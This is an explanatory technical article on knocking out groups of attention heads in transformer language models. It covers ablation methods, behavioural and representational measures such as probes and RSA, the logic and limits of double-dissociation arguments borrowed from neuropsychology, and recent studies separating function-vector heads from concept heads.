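# Knocking Out Groups of Attention Heads to Separate a Model's Behaviour from Its Internal Representations

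## Attention heads, knockouts and the two things measured

A head knockout is an experiment on a language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Researchers switch off some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and measure what the model has lost. The model's answers may get worse, or they may stay as good while a concept such as "opposite of" becomes harder to read from its internal activity. When removing one set of heads damages only the answers and removing another set damages only the internal concept, some researchers infer that the model has two separate mechanisms. Others doubt the inference, or doubt that the measurements are good enough to support it. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and several of the central papers are preprints.

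### Inside one layer

The models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep one long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the sum of a fixed code for the token and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

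Each layer has an attention block, made of several heads, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it runs on a laptop, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total.

A head works in steps. It takes the residual vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W_V^h$, which gives a much shorter "value" vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It also computes a set of weights $A^h_{ij}$ that fix how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$ up to and including itself. The weights for one position add up to 1. The head's output at position $i$ is then the weighted sum

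$$z_{h,i} = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h\, x_j .$$

This vector is too short to add to the residual stream. A further matrix, the output projection $W_O$, brings it up to size. In most code the layer joins the outputs of all its $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the joined vector by $W_O$ once, which makes it look as if the heads act as a block. Elhage and colleagues show that they don't. Cut $W_O$ into one slice per head, and (dropping the position index) the update that the attention block adds to the stream becomes

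$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_{O,h}\, z_h .$$

So the update is a sum with one term per head, which gives "removing a head" a clear meaning.

### What a knockout takes away

A knockout, or zero ablation, sets $z_h$ to zero before the output projection, which removes the term $W_{O,h} z_h$ from the sum. The other terms in that layer do not change, because the heads of one layer run in parallel on the same input. Later layers receive an input without that term, so they compute different attention weights and outputs. The measured effect of a knockout therefore includes both the missing term and the changes it causes in later layers. Applying the zero after the projection would affect all the heads at once. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports finding this mistake in existing code.

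Mean ablation replaces $z_h$ with its average $\bar z_h$ over many texts. The difference is easiest to see in what each method subtracts from the residual stream:

$$\text{zero ablation: } W_{O,h}\, z_h \qquad\qquad \text{mean ablation: } W_{O,h}\,(z_h - \bar z_h).$$

If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, mean ablation removes almost nothing. Zero ablation removes that vector, and the model may perform much worse if later layers rely on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the usual reason for preferring mean ablation, that it lowers the risk of activations that never occur when the model runs normally.

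The term "knockout" predates the present debate. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described removing a head's contribution as "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. They targeted induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". Knocking these heads out of small models, one at a time, greatly reduced the models' ability to predict later text from earlier text. The published plots come from a gentler procedure than the plain knockout. The researchers ran the model once to record all its attention weights, then ran it again without the head while holding the weights at their recorded values, so that later heads still drew on the same positions.

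To find out how many heads a model needs, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$ and removed heads by setting $\xi_h$ to 0. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, only 8 of 96 heads changed the translation score significantly when removed alone, and half of those eight removals improved it. The models they studied were much smaller than today's, so these proportions should not be applied to current systems. Later experiments remove heads in groups because of the finding that removing a single head usually seems to have no effect.

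### Scoring the answers

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) uses prompts such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?". The examples illustrate a relation, here the antonym, and the right continuation is "Dirty". A behavioural measure scores the model's output on such a prompt.

Accuracy is the cruder option. It counts the share of prompts on which the model's most probable continuation is the right one. Huang's version requires a match at every token of the answer. The finer measure is the log-probability of the right answer, which adds up over the answer's tokens:

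$$\log p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each step the experimenter supplies the correct earlier tokens, so an early mistake doesn't affect the score for later tokens. Suppose a knockout lowers the model's probability for "Dirty" from 0.60 to 0.45, and no alternative is above 0.30. The prompt is still correct when scored by accuracy, but the log-probability has fallen from −0.51 to −0.80. Two experimenters could therefore run the same knockout and report "no effect" if they measured accuracy or "a clear effect" if they measured log-probability.

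### Scoring the representation

A representation measure shows how well one can read a concept from the model's internal activations, regardless of the model's answer. Knocking out a head leaves nothing to read in its output, so one must then read the concept from the residual stream or from heads that are still running.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect activation vectors from many prompts, label each with its concept, and fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that distinguishes the labels. They then test the probe on prompts not used in the fitting. If the probe identifies the concept well above chance, the activations contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Huang places "decodability" low on a ladder of causal claims, above mere correlation and below the effect of an intervention, which seems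 right.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitting. It checks whether prompts that share a concept also produce similar activations. Take four prompts, two concepts in two formats:

1. antonyms, as an open-ended question
2. antonyms, as multiple choice
3. plurals, as an open-ended question
4. plurals, as multiple choice

Run each through the model, record one head's output, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With invented numbers, the similarity matrix $S$ might look as follows. Beside it stands the same-concept matrix $C$, which has a 1 wherever two prompts share a concept, whatever their format:

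$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.3 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both matrices are symmetric and their diagonals carry no information, so only the six entries below the diagonal are compared. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ ranks these entries by size within each matrix and measures how well the two rankings agree, regardless of the sizes themselves. Tied entries each get the average of the ranks they span.

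| Pair of prompts | Similarity | Place in order | Same concept | Place in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The RSA score is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of places. Each column averages 3.5. Multiplying the deviations from 3.5 row by row and adding them gives 9, the squared deviations add up to 17.5 and 12, and so

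$$\rho = \frac{9}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 12}} \approx 0.62 .$$

This head groups prompts mainly by concept, but format also has some effect. Prompts 1 and 3 share only the open-ended layout, yet they come out more alike than the two plural prompts. Swapping those two pairs in the ranking would raise the score to 0.83, the maximum for this example because ties in the same-concept column make a perfect 1 impossible. Comparing the same similarities with a same-format matrix gives 0.21. A head would score exactly 0 for concept if its two most similar pairs shared a format and the same-concept pairs came next.

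Opiełka and colleagues do this for seven concepts, including antonym, translation and singular–plural, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. Fifty prompts for each combination give 1,050 prompts, which form about 550,000 pairs, and each head gets one concept score.

A probe and RSA can give different results for the same head. A probe can succeed if just one direction in the head's output vector separates the concepts, regardless of the rest of the vector. RSA uses the whole vector, so if format dominates the output and the concept accounts for only a small part of it, the RSA score may be close to zero even though a probe succeeds.

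### Restoring a head instead of removing it

Activation patching runs the logic of a knockout backwards: the experimenter breaks the prompt, puts back one head's normal output, and checks how much of the right answer returns. The broken prompt in the antonym case reads "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", where the examples no longer illustrate any relation and "Dirty" becomes improbable. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the score that later work on these heads builds on. Write $a_h = W_{O,h} z_h$ for the head's output after projection, and $\bar a_h^{\,d}$ for its average over the intact prompts of task $d$. For a broken prompt $\tilde p$ with right answer $y$, let $f(\tilde p)[y]$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$. The head's average indirect effect is

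$$\mathrm{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_d} \Big( f\big(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,d}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] \Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of tasks and $\tilde P_d$ the set of broken prompts for task $d$. If "Dirty" goes from 0.05 to 0.12 when the head's average is put in, that prompt contributes 0.07. Todd and colleagues average over tasks; Opiełka and colleagues use the same formula but average over every combination of concept and format. Heads at the top of this list go by the name of function-vector heads, and heads at the top of the RSA list by the name of concept heads.

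### Why groups, and how a score picks them

Redundancy is the main reason to remove several heads together. Kadem and Zheng describe the simplest case, in which two components do the same job, so removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar possibility for transformers, where a later feed-forward layer may use two heads but work tolerably well with one. Someone who tests these heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

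But nobody can test every group. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small already allow some 770 trillion different groups of ten. Michel and colleagues met this problem in 2019 and got round it by giving every head a score, sorting the heads by it, and removing them in that order. Their score was the average size of the change in the model's error for a small change in the mask variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| .$$

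They wanted a smaller model, so they removed the least important heads first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, a model Google released in 2018, before performance dropped noticeably. Knockouts today usually start with the most important heads, because the aim is to damage the model and see what kind of damage results.

The procedure is otherwise much the same: score every head, sort the heads by score, and remove the top $k$. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses two scores, one for sensitivity to a problem's content and one for sensitivity to its abstract form. It zeroes the top $k$ heads on each list, for every $k$ from 0 to half the model's heads, and compares the results with those from zeroing randomly drawn heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026)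 instead sorts heads by how far their output on a task departs from their average over a text corpus, which is similar to the quantity that mean ablation removes. The choice of $k$ is mostly convention. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and from 100 heads in the largest Llama 2, roughly 2% of the heads in each model.

Scoring heads can take a lot of compute because full patching needs a separate run for each head on each prompt. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of the swap from a gradient, without making the swap. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the two methods on Llama 3.1 70B. The estimated effects correlate at 0.98 with the measured ones, and the two top-20 lists share 95% of their heads. The correlation between the two full orderings is only 0.60, presumably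 because most heads have effects near zero and their order is close to noise. This hardly matters for picking a small group, but it might for a group that includes heads far down the list.

The same paper distinguishes a head's geometry (which prompts produce similar outputs from it), the predicted gain from restoring the head, and the loss from removing it along with others. A patching score concerns restoring one head on a broken prompt, while a knockout removes many heads on an intact prompt. A high patching score is a reason to include a head in the group, but only the knockout measures what the model loses without that group.

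## What a double dissociation can and cannot establish

The argument from double dissociation comes from the study of brain injuries and is some sixty years older than the transformer. Researchers in that field first debated most of the points now disputed about its use in language models.

### Two injuries and two tasks

Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that, even if the same damage left touch intact, it would be premature to conclude that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with vision more easily impaired by damage.

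*Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's account of the method by Davies (2010), illustrates this worry with Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it occurred, seriously disrupted a rat's learned habit of running a complex maze. Rats could still run a simpler maze with half the cortex gone. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simpler one, but nobody would conclude that rats have separate brain systems for hard and easy mazes.

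In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. This may only show that the impaired task is harder. In 1988, the psychologist Tim Shallice called such cases resource artefacts and gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. A head knockout that lowers accuracy but leaves concept RSA unchanged is also a single dissociation and may have the same explanation. Slight damage may well show up in accuracy first, because RSA pools hundreds of thousands of prompt pairs.

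Teuber's remedy was to look for an injury in a different place with the opposite result. In the best-known pair of memory patients, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgery on both temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. HM's case fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything reached long-term memory through the short-term store. KF's case did not fit, because a damaged short-term store should have kept new material out of long-term memory. Shallice recalled calling the case "theoretically impossible" when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first told him about it.

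Neuropsychologists have to assume that HM and KF had the same mental architecture before their injuries. Researchers who study language models don't need this assumption, because they can damage two identical copies of a model. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage only removes parts and that the rest keep working as before. This second assumption is less safe in a transformer, where later components may partly make up for a missing one.

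### Why the results have to cross

Suppose that one shared quantity lies behind both measures, for instance the total amount of useful signal that reaches the later layers. Call the amount left after a knockout $r$. Accuracy is then some function $g_1(r)$ and concept RSA some function $g_2(r)$. The two functions can have any shape, so long as neither ever falls when $r$ rises. Removing group A leaves $r_A$, and removing group B leaves $r_B$. In a strict double dissociation, accuracy is lower without A than without B, and RSA is lower without B than without A:

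$$g_1(r_A) < g_1(r_B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_2(r_A) > g_2(r_B).$$

If $r_A$ were at least as large as $r_B$, accuracy without A would be at least as high as accuracy without B, which contradicts the left-hand inequality. So $r_A < r_B$. By the same argument, the right-hand inequality gives $r_A > r_B$. These cannot both be true, so no single quantity of this kind can produce the result.

Each inequality compares the two knockouts on one measure. As Davies explains, Shallice showed that comparing the two measures within each knockout is not enough. Suppose picture naming withstands light damage and then collapses, while spelling declines steadily. A lightly injured patient might score 95% at naming and 70% at spelling, and a badly injured patient 5% and 20%. The lightly injured patient does better on both tasks, and different amounts of damage to a single system account for all four scores.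 The scores look like a double dissociation only because each patient is better at a different task.

The proof also assumes that both measures move in the same direction as $r$ changes, which may not hold for accuracy and concept RSA. If a knockout removes information about the prompt's format, the representations of prompts that share a concept may become more similar, so that concept RSA rises while accuracy falls. A change in one quantity, the amount of format information left, could then produce a crossing by itself.

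Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, in 1988 and returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). The test requires a crossing and another pair of conditions in which both measures rise or fall together. Kadlec and van Rooij explain why in *Beyond Existence*. If both measures depend monotonically on one quantity, in either direction, then plotting one against the other gives a curve that only rises or only falls. Such a curve can't produce both patterns, because a joint change requires it to rise and a crossing requires it to fall. In a head experiment, the extra pair of conditions requires one more run, with both groups of heads knocked out, to check that accuracy and RSA are both lower than in the intact model.

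### What the proof leaves open

A double dissociation can rule out a single shared quantity, but that doesn't establish two separate mechanisms. In a language model, it is also a fairly weak result, since the residual stream at one position holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few people would expect a single number to account for everything measured on it.

Davies describes a system in which two tasks both use the same two modules. If each task depends heavily on a different module, partial damage to each module produces a perfect double dissociation, even though neither module is specific to one task. Shallice gives an example without modules. One patient might be blind 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but see well at 9 degrees, and another patient the reverse. Together they form a double dissociation, but the cells that process the two locations are parts of one continuous map.

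Nor do two quantities have to be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij constructed an example in which one fully determines the other. In a slightly adapted version, let the strength $p$ of one process run from 0 to 1, let the strength of the other be $q = 1 - p^2$, and let the two measures be

$$t_1 = p + q = 1 + p - p^2, \qquad t_2 = p .$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, both measures rise, $t_1$ from 1 to 1.25. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 1, $t_2$ keeps rising while $t_1$ falls back to 1. Someone who saw only the two measures would find a full reversed association, even though $p$ alone determines both. To exclude such cases, one has to assume that the two processes also rise and fall together, which is a strong assumption about the inside of a brain or a transformer.

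The most cited objection, Plaut's (1995) *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a working example to challenge the view of the mind as a collection of encapsulated modules, each dedicated to one function. The real patients to be explained included CAV, who read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. The patients' scores cross in the strict sense, because CAV was better than PW at abstract words and worse at concrete words.

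Plaut damaged a small artificial network that turned spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. According to Bullinaria in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning, 61 for speech sounds, and several intermediate layers of ten units each, and was trained on 40 words. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the first intermediate layer, the network lost most of its ability to read abstract words but could still read more of the concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to a set of "clean-up" units, it lost more of its ability to read concrete words than abstract ones.

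Every word used both sets of connections. The letter connections produced a rough guess at the meaning, and a loop through the clean-up units then refined it. In this network, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the loop drew them more strongly towards the right meaning. The network could therefore still reach the right meaning of a concrete word after a poor first guess, but damage to the loop impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. This is a working example of Davies's system of two shared modules. The proof still holds, because the state of the letter connections and the state of the loop are two quantities, but two quantities do not imply that each task has its own module.

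Bullinaria replies that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". He grants that the two damaged sites were not modules in the conventional sense, but they did contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and he argues that this should be expected to produce a double dissociation. His own simulations show a more practical danger. Small networks gave double dissociations in arbitrary directions, because a single connection could contribute so much to an output that losing it swung the result. With many more units, typically tens or hundreds of times the minimum needed for the task, these became single dissociations, in which items that the network had learned more easily withstood more damage. But he also reports that a large network without modules can still give a strong double dissociation when some items are regular but rare and others are irregular but common.

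In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett report apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argue that these are chance results from the expected tails of a bell curve. Selecting groups after seeing the results makes this problem worse. Suppose someone knocks out 1,000 random head groups in a model where accuracy and RSA vary independently and normally. About 16 groups will fall more than two standard deviations below average on accuracy while staying within one standard deviation of average on RSA, and about 16 will do the opposite. Picking one group from each set then produces a double dissociation by chance alone. Choosing the groups in advance, by a score computed on other prompts, removes this selection problem.

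*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes an experiment that systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts really were separate. It concludes that double dissociations in such a system typically fail to reveal its modules. So double dissociations can occur in systems without modules, and can fail to reveal modules that do exist.

Davies defends the inference from double dissociations by arguing that careful practitioners never claimed it was a proof. Teuber did write of "conclusive proof", but in 1968 the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz was already calling the inference logically insufficient, and he later described it as a pragmatic argument that was no less valuable for that. Davies treats a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which favours whichever theory explains it best. He notes that nobody publishes papers saying that reaction times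 don't mean much. KF's case mattered because a theory of memory with two routes could explain it and the prevailing theory could not. Chater similarly argues that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

This defence seems right, but it requires more of an experimenter than the proof does. The strength of an inference to the best explanation depends on which rival explanations the experimenter has considered. Since Plaut, those have to include the possibility that both measures rely on the same components, but to different degrees.

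### An invented experiment

The two measures are of different kinds, so a large effect has to be defined separately for each. The following table uses invented numbers for a model that loses group A, group B, or one of 20 random groups of the same size. The last two columns show how far each result is from the random groups' average, in standard deviations of those groups.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Concept RSA | Accuracy, in random SDs | Concept RSA, in random SDs |
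|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.30 | | |
| group A | 0.50 | 0.28 | −6.5 | −1.0 |
| group B | 0.74 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| random groups, average | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| random groups, standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the drop in RSA from the drop in accuracy can hide a double dissociation. Removing group A lowers accuracy by 0.30 and RSA by 0.02, and the difference of 0.28 suggests that the group matters more for behaviour than for representations. Removing group B lowers accuracy by 0.06 and RSA by 0.05, a difference of 0.01, so group B also appears to matter slightly more for behaviour.

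Accuracy is a share of prompts and RSA is a rank correlation, so a difference between them has no unit. Their ranges also differ. With seven equally common concepts, as in the experiment by Opiełka and colleagues, ties limit concept RSA to at most about 0.60, whereas accuracy can reach 1.

The random groups supply a yardstick for each measure separately. Removing any 20 or 30 heads costs this model some accuracy, and group B costs no more than a typical random group. RSA hardly moves under random removal, so a value of 0.25 is far outside the usual range. For a result $x$, with random average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the entry is

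$$d = \frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad \frac{0.25 - 0.29}{0.01} = -4.0 .$$

Twenty random groups give only estimates of $m$ and $s$. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, object to the same shortcut in single-patient studies, where researchers treat a modest control sample as the whole population. They use the $t$ distribution instead, which accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates. Applying their method here divides $d$ by $\sqrt{1 + 1/20}$, which changes it from −4.0 to −3.9. The usual 5% threshold with 20 groups is ±2.09, so the correction makes little difference in this example, but it would matter with five random groups.

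The crossing needs a separate check because the proof compares A with B, not each with the random average. On RSA the two differ by 0.03. If A and B were two more random draws, their difference would have a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.014. The observed difference is 2.1 times that, which barely clears the threshold, although group B's own effect looked very strong. Davies notes that both halves of a double dissociation may look convincing while one of the comparisons the argument depends on is not significant.

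The rescaled scores of −6.5 and −4.0 measure how unusual each result is among random groups. They don't show that A does more harm to behaviour than B does to the representation. They also depend on the method for drawing the random groups, about which there is much disagreement.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran a real experiment with two head groups in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They started from induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, and asked whether a model repeating meaningful text copies it token by token or word by word. The two can differ because a word such as "waxwing" can consist of several tokens ("w", "ax" and "wing").

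The researchers chose the heads using two patching scores. For the concept-copying score, the prompt contains a string of random tokens, a word of several tokens, the same random string again, and then the word's first token. A corrupted version replaces the entire first half with other random tokens, which removes the word to be copied. The researchers took a head's output from the intact prompt at the last random token before the word's first token reappears, inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt, and measured how much the probability of the word's *second* token increased. A head's score is the average increase over 1,024 multi-token names and terms. If the word begins with the tokens "w" and "ax", the model is about to predict "w" at the patched position, so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later presumably carries information about the whole word. The token-copying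 score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the change in probability of the token immediately after the patched position.

The two scores pick out largely different heads. Across the heads of a model they are uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The concept-copying heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers, while the token-copying heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. (These concept-copying heads are not the "concept heads" of Opiełka and colleagues, who select heads by RSA.)

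Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the top $k$ heads on each list, using averages over 1,024 documents. Each test prompt contained a numbered list of ten words and the start of a parallel list, which the model had to continue with English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or plain copies. One version used random tokens, which the model could only copy verbatim. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and scored whether the model got the first token of the answer right.

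In Llama 2 7B, removing the concept-copying heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not harm nonsense copying. Removing the token-copying heads made nonsense copying fail but did not harm the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, as one would expect if either kind of head is enough for that task. Each removal serves as a control for the other. Removing $k$ token-copying heads does not harm translation, so the number of heads removed cannot explain why translation accuracy falls when $k$ concept-copying heads are removed.

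With the top 32 token-copying heads removed, about 3% of the model's heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and several phrases moved or disappeared. Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They call 32 heads a sweet spot because the effect is visible but the models have not yet stopped copying altogether. These examples illustrate the effect but do not show how often it occurs.

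The separation is less clear in the other models. In all four models, removing the concept-copying heads hurts tasks about meaning much more than surface tasks, although in OLMo 2 it also damages nonsense copying. In Pythia, removing the token-copying heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia's paraphrases are poor with 32 heads removed, and it copies more faithfully with only 16 removed. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because only one of the models trained on so little data. In Llama 2 7B, the separation is weaker for words of a single token.

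The same paper shows why it is risky to infer what heads do from a loss of accuracy alone. Removing either the concept-copying heads or the function-vector heads reduces translation accuracy, but patching shows that the two groups have different roles. The researchers took the output of the concept-copying heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and put it into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When they patched the function-vector heads instead, the model still translated the original word, but for some pairs of languages the output language changed. A translation needs both the right word and the right language, so losing either lowers accuracy, and the knockouts alone could make the two groups look like parts of one mechanism.

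This double dissociation is strong in the Llama models, but it is between two tasks, both measured by accuracy and therefore by behaviour. A dissociation between behaviour and representation needs a measure of each. Feucht and colleagues infer from the model's outputs that the concept-copying heads carry meanings, but the knockouts do not test whether one can still read a concept from the internal activity once those heads are gone.

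### Language against arithmetic

A preprint from October 2026 compares tasks on a larger scale, with a method that reverses the knockout. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit here is a set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers, selected by an estimate of how much each connection matters for the task. The researchers kept the top 2.5% of connections running on a normal prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and fed all the others with activity from a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". If $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the right answer ("are") over the wrong one ("is"), the circuit's faithfulness is

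$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

averaged over 500 pairs of prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit restores the normal preference in full, and 0 that it restores nothing. A knockout tests whether the model needs certain components, and this procedure tests whether those components are enough. Applying the circuit for one task to the prompts of another gives scores like these for Qwen3-8B:

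| Circuit kept | On arithmetic | On subject–verb agreement | On pronoun gender | On naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Each column has its own scale, so only scores in the same column can be compared fairly. The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for language, but the linguistic circuits restore between 0.23 and 0.29 on arithmetic, up to nearly half of what the arithmetic circuit restores. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two domains are "largely" dissociated, and the qualifier matters because the separation is only partial in this second direction.

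Every pair of tasks in the table satisfies the crossing condition, including pairs of linguistic tasks, so the crossing alone can't mark a boundary between language and arithmetic. The case for that boundary has to come from the degree of transfer between tasks, which varies from model to model. On subject–verb agreement, the circuit for naming a category ("roses, and other … flowers") does hardly better than the arithmetic circuit, but in Llama 3.1 8B the category circuit restores 0.56 and the arithmetic circuit 0.25.

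Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) had met the same difficulty in an earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, which compared five tasks about the form of language with five that require reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the two kinds of task shared few connections, but so did the circuits for different formal tasks, so low overlap alone could not establish a dissociation between the two kinds. A divide appeared only when they tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Kisako and colleagues add that even circuits with little overlap need not be independent, because the few connections they share may matter a great deal.

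## The view that some heads produce the answer and others hold the concept

A model that completes "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" with "Dirty" seems to need some internal representation of "opposite". Opiełka and colleagues argue that function-vector heads produce the answer, using a version of the concept tied to the layout of the prompt, while a largely separate set of concept heads carries a general version and contributes little to the answer. They reject the natural guess that the general representation produces the answer, which they call the single-circuit hypothesis.

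### Two lists with few heads in common

The experiment covered Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The concepts were antonym, translation, singular–plural, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet) and present–past. Open-ended prompts contained five worked examples, and multiple-choice prompts contained three. Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head once by patching score and once by concept RSA, then counted the heads that appeared at the top of both lists. The last column below adds the overlap expected by chance, which averages $K^2/N$ for two random lists of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads.

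| Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The two top-20 lists share between zero and four heads. They would share most of their heads if the same heads did both jobs, so this is good evidence against a single circuit. It is not evidence that having one role makes a head less likely to have the other, because two unrelated top-20 lists would share less than one head on average in every one of these models. Further down, the lists share three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so a head with a high concept score is more likely than others to have a high patching score.

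The two kinds of head are at similar depths. Both scores, averaged over the heads in each layer, rise and fall at roughly the same layers, so the split can't simply be between early and late layers.

The outputs of the two groups also cluster differently across prompts. Adding up the outputs of the top few function-vector heads on a prompt gives a function vector, and doing the same with concept heads gives a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors of prompts with the same question type have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts cover seven different concepts. When the concept is the same but one prompt is open-ended and the other is multiple-choice, the function vectors are nearly at right angles. Concept vectors cluster by concept across formats, though not perfectly. Their average similarity within a question type is 0.55, so they retain some information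 about format.

Opiełka and colleagues also tested multiple-choice prompts that the model had to answer with the word itself instead of a letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the letter answers don't fully explain why multiple-choice prompts separate from the others.

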